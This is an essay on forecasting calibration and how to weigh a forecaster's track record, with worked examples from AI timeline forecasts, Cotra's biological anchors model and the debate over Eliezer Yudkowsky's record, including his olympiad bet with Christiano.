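In another example, Anton and Ana look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, but only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time. If each simply adopts that rate, Anton becomes 60% confident in the right answer and Ana 60% confident in the wrong one, and Anton gets no credit for reasoning well. Under an amended rule, both should be 60% confident in whichever conclusion the evidence favours. This gives Anton credit, but Ana can't follow the rule because she doesn't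 know that she made a mistake.

For a forecaster deciding what to believe, that is a strong objection to the amended rule. She can't tell by introspection whether she is like Anton or like Ana, and her record is one of the few things that might help her find out.

A forecaster's record matters less to other people than to the forecaster. Someone on the ground who has worked from the same readings as the pilot and reached the same result has no reason to give up his conclusion when he hears that she may be short of oxygen, because he isn't relying on her reasoning. To this extent, the claim that a fully checked argument makes the arguer's record irrelevant is true. If he radios his answer to the pilot, she can go back to believing her own.

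How many flawed arguments a check catches depends on who does the checking. Suppose 20% of a forecaster's arguments contain a serious flaw, and no check rejects a sound argument. An independent checker who catches 90% of the flawed arguments would pass 82 of every 100 arguments, and 2 of those (about 2.4%) would be flawed. If the forecaster checks her own work and catches only half of the flawed arguments, she would pass 90, and 10 of those (about 11%) would be flawed. The share could be even higher among her most important arguments if they contain an error she always makes and never notices.

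Arguments about transformative technology are also hard to check completely. A reader can check Ines's arithmetic on the cost of computing, but can only accept her judgement of how quickly firms will hand over their office work or replace it with his own. Her forecasting record is still relevant to that estimate.

It is circular for a forecaster to use her current opinions to restore trust in her own judgement. Philosophers discuss a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable. He decides whether each of his past diagnoses was correct by how confident he feels about it, finds an excellent record, and concludes that he is reliable. A forecaster who marks her unresolved predictions "on track" because she still believes them makes the same mistake.

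### Why a Bayesian expects to be well calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Philip Dawid (1982) proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. A coherent Bayesian is someone whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who updates them by Bayes' rule. Dawid wrote that the result has "destructive implications for the theory of coherence."

The reasoning is short. Suppose a forecaster makes her forecasts one at a time and learns each outcome before making the next. Let *Y* be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the probability she gives it in the light of everything so far. By her own reckoning, the expected value of *Y* − *p* is zero every time, because otherwise she would have given a different *p*. Positive and negative gaps should therefore cancel out over a long series. Over *n* forecasts, the standard deviation of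 the average gap is at most:

1 / (2√n)

This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If she gives each of 100 events a 30% chance, she must be about 95% sure that between 21 and 39 of them will happen. For an endless series of such events, she must be certain that the frequency will settle at exactly 30%.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 events happen. By her own probabilities, the chance of 60 or more was less than one in a billion. An onlooker would say that she is badly calibrated, but she can't coherently have taken that possibility seriously. If she had, she would have raised her forecasts above 30% as the surprises accumulated. She can use Bayes' rule to update only among the possibilities she allowed for at the start, so she needs some other method if she discovers that she left out the right one.

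Starting with some probability that she is biased does not solve the problem. Her forecasts would then account for the suspected bias, and the theorem would apply to the adjusted forecasts, so she would still expect them to be well calibrated. The same is true of any other doubts she includes.

The theorem assumes that forecasters learn each outcome before making the next forecast, so it is less of a problem for long-range forecasters. Someone who makes a whole set of similar forecasts before any of them has resolved should expect to be calibrated on that set only if she regards the events as independent. Petra's ten forecasts about robots, for example, all depended on one theory. She can coherently give each forecast 80% and still expect about 90% of them to come true if the theory is sound and about 40% if it isn't, so she should not be astonished if only four come true.

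### Shift, widen or rebuild

A forecaster who finds she is miscalibrated therefore has to correct herself from outside her original model. She can shift her numbers, lower her confidence or replace the model.

Shifting forecasts makes sense when the errors are mostly in one direction and of similar size. The thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted, but they finished in roughly the order they expected. Someone who knew this could multiply their next predictions by 1.6 and keep the information in them.

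Lower confidence is the better remedy when a forecaster's errors fall on both sides. If her dates are sometimes ten years too early and sometimes ten years too late, she gains nothing by moving them, but she can give a range of twenty years instead of five. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) draw a related distinction between learning that one's judgement is unreliable, so that it doesn't track the truth well, and learning that it tends to point to the wrong answer. They argue that the two discoveries call for extremely different responses. A forecaster who makes the first discovery should trust her judgement less, while one who makes the second can use hers as a guide to what is false.

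Replacing the model makes sense when the errors have a common cause. Four of Ines's AI forecasts failed because firms were slow to change how they work. If she adds seven years to her forecast of 2040, the correction will be wrong for any job that doesn't depend on firms reorganising. She would do better to add a separate estimate of how long firms take to adopt new software, which she can check against other technologies.

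*AI 2027* provides an example of the first kind of correction. After publishing the scenario in April 2025, its forecasters graded its predictions for 2025 and used the measured pace of progress to adjust their dates. This is good practice because the grading lets them revise the main forecast while it is still open.

The method depends on an assumption about whether a slower pace continues. Suppose, for illustration, that progress in the rest of 2025 was two thirds as fast as the scenario described. A milestone forecast for the end of 2027 was 32 months away when the scenario came out. At two thirds of the pace, it would take 48 months and arrive in spring 2029. But if progress was slow only in those first nine months and then returned to the forecast pace, the milestone would slip by three months, to spring 2028. Nine months of results aren't enough to tell which calculation is right, because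 AI systems speed up AI research in the scenario, so the pace isn't supposed to be constant. Measuring the pace also tests only the steady, measurable part of the forecast, while much of the disagreement about the scenario is over what happens when AI does most of the research.

### Ajeya Cotra's revisions

Cotra's model, which Luu criticised for its wide range of answers, shows how hard it can be to know which correction to make. Her 2020 report, usually called "biological anchors", used comparisons with biology, such as the amount of computation in a human brain, to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Its central estimate was around the 2050s. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, she moved her own forecast earlier.

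Nobody can yet score Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, but people can already check its inputs. According to a sympathetic diagnosis in 2026, most of her model had held up, but her estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result was too low. She had relied on the only study that had tried to measure this rate, and had rounded its figure down. On this account, even rounding up would have left her date much too late, so the remedy is to replace that input and keep the rest of the model.

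A less flattering explanation is that a date in the 2050s sounded reasonable in 2020, so if the algorithms figure had been higher, some other figure would have ended up lower. The critic who suggested this attributed it to the wishful or cautious thinking that everyone does, not to dishonesty on Cotra's part. He pointed out that her 2022 revision listed about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which was simply a higher figure for algorithms. She had also written that most of the changes came from thinking and talking to people rather than from events. Opinion around her had been moving toward earlier dates too.

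Cotra probably had little freedom to choose the algorithms figure, since there was only one study, but that doesn't answer the point about the other inputs. Still, anyone who thinks hard about a model for two years may find several real mistakes. If most people had been expecting AI too late, her corrections and the general change of opinion would both go the same way for good reasons. The evidence isn't enough to choose between the two explanations.

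A wrong input and a bias towards respectable answers call for different remedies. If Cotra got one input wrong, her other estimates deserve as much trust as before. If she was steering towards a respectable answer, replacing an input would not help, because she could compensate elsewhere. A modeller can guard against this by settling each input, or having other people settle it, before anyone calculates the result. A reader who only guesses at her motives has a weaker basis for a correction, because he can find a motive for whichever error he already suspects.

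### Correcting too much

The fourth student study also shows how a correction can overshoot. The students remembered finishing work about 1.3 days before the deadline, and the average deadline was about ten and a half days away. If they had expected to finish equally close to the deadline this time, they would have predicted about 9.2 days. They actually took about 6.7, so that prediction would have been two and a half days too pessimistic, an error roughly twice as large as the optimistic error of the students who had no prompt. Buehler and colleagues conclude that the students were right to be more optimistic than their history implied, but went too far.

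A correction that is right on average can still be wrong for most of the people who use it. Many of the thesis students finished within five or ten days of their prediction, while a minority were very late and raised the average delay to three weeks. Adding three weeks to every prediction would remove the overall bias, but predictions that had been nearly right would then be off by about two weeks or more.

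Forecasters also overshoot because part of any error is luck. Suppose a forecaster has no bias, and her errors are random and independent. If she corrects each new forecast by the whole of her last error, she combines the last random error with the new one, which doubles the variance of her errors and increases her typical error by about 41%. If she has a bias, correcting for part of the last error is usually better than correcting for all of it. If she expects bias and luck to be equally large, she should correct for half of a single error, or for 80% of the average of four independent errors.

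A lesson that is correct for one technology can also be harmful for the next. Forecasters underestimated the cost of nuclear power, for example, but overestimated the cost of solar.

Corrections for social pressure can go wrong in the same way. Respectable opinion may have pushed Cotra's first date too late. It has since moved towards earlier dates, so the same pressure may now make forecasts too early. Someone who still corrects for the 2020 mistake by bringing every date forward would then add to the new error.

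## A full example: the dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated human extinction from AI as nearly certain. He has probably spent more time on this danger than anyone else, and he helped found the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some readers moved towards his view simply because he held it, which is known as deference.

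Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people were deferring too much to Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky's record on technology was mixed at best and showed a tendency to express dramatic views too confidently. In his view, Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from AI with the wrong goals at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

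### Garfinkel's examples

Garfinkel considered two of his examples fairly clear misses. In an essay last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, "no later than 2010". He thought people would then destroy themselves unless somebody built a superintelligent AI first. In 2001 he expected his small team to develop an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

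Garfinkel called three other examples disputable, because nobody yet knows whether Yudkowsky was wrong. The first was his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. The second was his treatment of the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive. Yudkowsky remembers giving doom about a 50% chance in the early 2010s, when Garfinkel thinks the arguments had important gaps. The third was his reliance on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Garfinkel's last example was that Yudkowsky had apparently never publicly taken his mixed record into account.

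Garfinkel describes these examples in the post as cherry-picked. He wrote that a complete survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky, and he estimated about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something.

### Grading the misses

The nanotechnology forecast was wrong about the date, but it is less clear what else it got wrong. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, pointed out that Yudkowsky wrote of the "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse", which might mean some terrible misuse rather than extinction. Yudkowsky's warning also depended on nanotechnology existing, so it remains untested. Bensinger added that Eric Drexler, the leading authority on nanotechnology, was about as overconfident, with estimates of 2013 or 2015. The error is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky if Drexler shared it, but Drexler was an enthusiast, and his dates don't show what most informed people expected.

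One commenter used the anthropic shadow argument to excuse the failure of a predicted extinction to happen, but dropped it when another compared the situation to sitting for twelve hours beside a supposed bomb that never explodes. Even if the argument had held, it wouldn't have excused the wrong date.

Yudkowsky's age is a better defence. He wrote most of the essay at 17 and apparently added the 2010 date at about 20. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared citing the essay to digging up someone's old school essays, and listed foolish things he had believed at that age. Garfinkel replied that few 20-year-olds conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. Bensinger thought that acting on the belief was to Yudkowsky's credit. That may be true, but acting on it also makes the forecast more informative, because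 he had clearly thought about the forecast and meant it.

Habryka defended the dates given in 2001 by noting that the text calls them only a guess. That makes them weak evidence of overconfidence, although the whole range had passed by the end of 2020 without such an AI. The plan is stronger evidence of overconfidence. Bensinger, who defends Yudkowsky on most points, said it was fair to criticise him for thinking his team's first, untested idea was very likely to work.

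The debate with Hanson is the hardest to grade because it contains several forecasts. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write an AI that would soon become enormously more capable by improving its own code. Hanson expected computing power and accumulated knowledge to matter more.

Hanson was closer on computing power, and even Bensinger accepts that Yudkowsky underestimated how much AI would need. As of October 2026, the leading systems have also come from large companies. But the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that modern AI fits Yudkowsky's picture better in another way, because one simple, general design now does work that Hanson expected to require many specialised systems. Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project that Garfinkel agrees now looks like a dead end. Whether AI will suddenly leap past human abilities is still unresolved.

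Yudkowsky says he came off better than Hanson in their debate. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has often debated Yudkowsky, thought Hanson looked better on how gradual and widespread progress would be, but bad at predicting dates. A judge can make either man the winner by choosing which parts of the debate to count.

### What the list leaves out

The first success Yudkowsky claims is his early judgement that human-level AI would matter at all. He says this held up better than what most people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, were saying at the time. A critic objected that such claims are too vague to count as a forecasting record. Someone else complained that the critic had welcomed Garfinkel's list of misses, which were just as hard to score. That complaint is fair, because loosely worded successes and failures should either both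 count or both be left out.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected more generally that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people without embarrassing misses have never made any big claims. He would defer more to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than to almost anyone else's, while correcting for overconfidence.

Ngo is right that ranking people by their number of misses would favour those who make no predictions. If nearly all original thinkers have misses like these, the misses do little to show which of them are reliable. But a bold thinker's probabilities may still be inaccurate. Garfinkel answered that the first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

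Gwern argued that expert opinion has moved a long way towards Yudkowsky since the 1990s, when almost nobody took AI risk seriously. Garfinkel replied by imagining a forecaster who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, but to figures much closer to zero than to 50%. The increase suggests that the forecaster had noticed something important, but not that 50% was right. It seems correct to treat the change in opinion about AI the same way. Bostrom also deserves some of the credit, since a commenter found a 1998 email in which he explained to Yudkowsky that a highly intelligent machine might have no motive to act morally.

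The list also leaves out some of Yudkowsky's errors. Bensinger says that Yudkowsky failed to foresee how successful deep learning would be, and that he thought computers would take longer to master Go than his colleague Carl Shulman expected. These errors were in the opposite direction from the early ones, which makes it harder to say that his dates are always too early and suggests that a reader should widen his forecasts instead of simply moving them later.

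In a long comment on what he would change, Garfinkel later admitted that the post hadn't done enough to support its main claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. He said that while reading old papers and mailing lists, he had formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career, and he wrote down the cases that came to mind first. When he realised he couldn't defend them as representative, he labelled them cherry-picked. He also said he would word his criticism of the 2008 debate more carefully and perhaps drop the example about coherence arguments, since Habryka and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had described a more favourable reading.

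He still thought the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Habryka objected that both clear misses came from the same very early stage of Yudkowsky's career, so they couldn't show what he was like at every stage.

### Which forecasts to count

The result depends heavily on which of Yudkowsky's forecasts a reader counts.

| Forecasts counted | Main cases | Result |
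|---|---|---|
| Dates for a transformative technology | Nanotechnology by 2010, transhuman AI around 2008 or 2010 | Both wrong |
| The same, without his work before 2003 | None that is clear | No result |
| How AI would develop | The 2008 debate, deep learning | Mixed and partly unresolved |
| Which subjects would become important | AI and its risks | Good, but hard to score |
| Forecasts with a stated probability | A bet on a mathematics contest | Better than his opponent's |

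The 2003 cut-off has a basis, since Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before then, but a forecaster's misses still count after he disavows them. Some commenters also wanted to count his great confidence in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Christiano replied that this wasn't really a question of track record, because nothing had happened since to score it against.

Garfinkel counts the nanotechnology forecast because it resembles the current one: in both, Yudkowsky expresses unusual confidence that a new technology will soon kill everyone. The forecasts are alike in that respect, but the first failed because the technology didn't arrive, while the current one depends mainly on whether people can control a technology that is already advancing quickly. The failed forecast is therefore better evidence about Yudkowsky's timing, and about his confidence in his own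 reasoning, than about how hard AI is to control.

### The olympiad bet

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find something to bet on. This was difficult because, although they disagreed about how AI would eventually transform the world, both expected recent trends to continue for a while. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before that year's contest. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave this an 8% chance and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as 16%.

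They scored the bet in bits, where one bit is enough evidence to double the odds. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because his 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was only slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%.

In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. He had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which by his rule was usually the sixth. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) notes that both systems solved every problem except the sixth.

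Someone who had trusted the two men equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much on this kind of question. Christiano at first suggested an adjustment of that size, but after a reader objected, he agreed that not updating much would be reasonable because neither man had thought carefully about the question. He also said the bet mainly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little bearing on whether AI progress is continuous.

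Yudkowsky's 16% looks better than the 2.3% that superforecasters gave nearly the same event in the persuasion tournament, but worse than the early prices on the prediction market, which stood at 58% before one trader bet them down to 40%. He too thought a gold medal unlikely, so the result is not much of a success for him. Many specialists were also surprised. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who in 2021 forecast a score of only 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

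Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that one of the winning systems mostly did what earlier models already had the potential to do. The best model available before the contest could sometimes solve a medium-difficulty problem. If the argument is right, the bet is good evidence about forecasts made in 2021 but weaker evidence about what will happen next.

The same event counts against part of what Yudkowsky said in 2008. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but two very large companies won the gold medals, and OpenAI's researcher credited his system's success partly to giving it more computing power while it worked. As of October 2026, nothing has settled Yudkowsky's main forecast. There are signs that experts still underestimate AI progress, but these support everyone who expected fast progress, including many people who think catastrophe is unlikely.

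### How much the early misses matter now

A rough calculation shows how much depends on Yudkowsky's age. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that he was overconfident about dramatic forecasts around 2000, and that each of the two clear misses is three times as likely if he was. If the misses were independent, they would raise the probability that he was overconfident to 90%. But he was in a hurry to build AI partly because he thought nanotechnology was close, so it is safer to count them as one miss, which gives 75%.

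The reader then has to decide how much a forecaster's habits at 20 reveal about him two decades later. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Yudkowsky's habits haven't changed, and that if they have, the early record says nothing about him now. The probability that he is still overconfident is:

0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 50% = 62.5%

The answer is 72.5% if there is a 90% chance that his habits are unchanged, and 52.5% if there is a 10% chance. The argument about his age can therefore change the answer by about 20 percentage points, while treating the two misses as independent would add only 7.5 points to the middle figure.

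The best evidence on whether Yudkowsky has changed is what he learned from his misses. Bensinger cites a 20,000-word series of essays by Yudkowsky about his early mistakes, with titles such as "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". Garfinkel replies that these essays mostly explain why Yudkowsky took so long to see the danger of AI, not why his dates were wrong. But Yudkowsky has also mocked his younger self, "a certain teenaged futurist", for saying in 1999 that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Habryka reads this passage, which Garfinkel may not have seen, as a plain admission of error.

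Yudkowsky now avoids naming years because he thinks the numbers would be worse than his intuitions. This prevents him from repeating the old mistake, but also means nobody can check whether his judgement of dates has improved.

### What a funder would do differently

Ngo and Shah agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident but disagreed about how much this matters to someone giving away money.

Shah argued that it can matter a lot. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction from a pandemic is useful in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it is useful in half of them, so the work is 5,000 times as valuable. Ngo thought that 99.99% was Yudkowsky's figure for a world without "miracles" and that his real estimate was about 95%, which would reduce the factor to 10.

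Ngo then did a different calculation for one of Shah's other examples, an organisation that would work on Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could get more done. Ngo assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right. Yudkowsky might say 90%, while Ngo said 10% and supposed for simplicity that all other AI safety researchers agreed with him. A funder who gives Yudkowsky no special weight would therefore use about 0.1. One who halves his figure to correct for overconfidence, and gives the result 30% of the weight, would get:

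0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 ≈ 0.2

The organisation then looks about twice as valuable, which Ngo considers a small difference given everything else a funder doesn't know. He later raised his own figure to 15 or 20%. At 20%, the two answers would be even closer, at 0.2 and 0.275.

Shah called this a crazy way to compare charities. By the same method, two people who are 70% and 50% sure that a deworming charity's supporters are right could disagree about its value by at most a factor of 1.4. A funder has to compare how much good each option would do as well as the probability that its supporters are right. Ngo replied that he wanted to divide resources among different people's views of the world, and use each view to decide the questions that are most important under that view. Shah agreed that this was reasonable, but pointed out that lowering someone's weight from 50% to 30%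 would still redirect a fifth of the money.

Both are partly right, because the answer depends on how much weight Yudkowsky's views already get. Suppose most researchers value a project at 1 and Yudkowsky values it at 1,000. A funder who gives him no weight values it at 1, one who gives him 10% at about 101, and one who gives him 30% at about 301. Moving from no weight to 10% raises the value about a hundredfold, while moving from 10% to 30% only triples it. Garfinkel's argument concerns the second kind of change, from one nonzero weight to another. He said he wasn't telling people to ignore Yudkowsky, only to stop giving him much more weight than the next dozen people they might listen to.

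The effect is smaller still for projects that Yudkowsky considers nearly worthless. If other researchers put the chance of doom at 50%, giving his 95% estimate a 30% weight lowers the value of the pandemic work by 27%. If his estimate were 99.99%, the value would fall by 30% instead, so his exact figure hardly matters once the funder has chosen the weight.

### What survives every choice of cases

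No reasonable selection of Yudkowsky's forecasts shows that he is unusually good at dating transformative technologies. The early dates were wrong, and without them there is almost nothing to score. The olympiad bet doesn't change this, since it was a single question about a contest less than four years away, and he gave the outcome only a 16% chance.

His record also can't justify anyone else's near-certainty of doom. That would take many resolved forecasts made with similar confidence, and he has none that clearly qualify. People who share his near-certainty need to rely on his arguments. No version of the record is evidence that AI is safe, either, and many other researchers are also worried about it.

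Yudkowsky also took AI seriously early, when very few people did, and that should probably count in his favor in any fair sample of his record. He shares the credit with Bostrom and others, but it is still a good reason to read him.

The claim that Yudkowsky has a lasting bias towards predicting doom depends on either counting what he wrote at 20 or assuming that his current forecast is wrong. The 2008 debate has no clear winner. Garfinkel's original conclusion, that Yudkowsky deserves no more weight than any other thoughtful person who has studied AI risk for years, is also unsettled. It is reasonable for a reader who mainly wants accurate probabilities, but someone looking for neglected dangers has a good case for giving him more weight.
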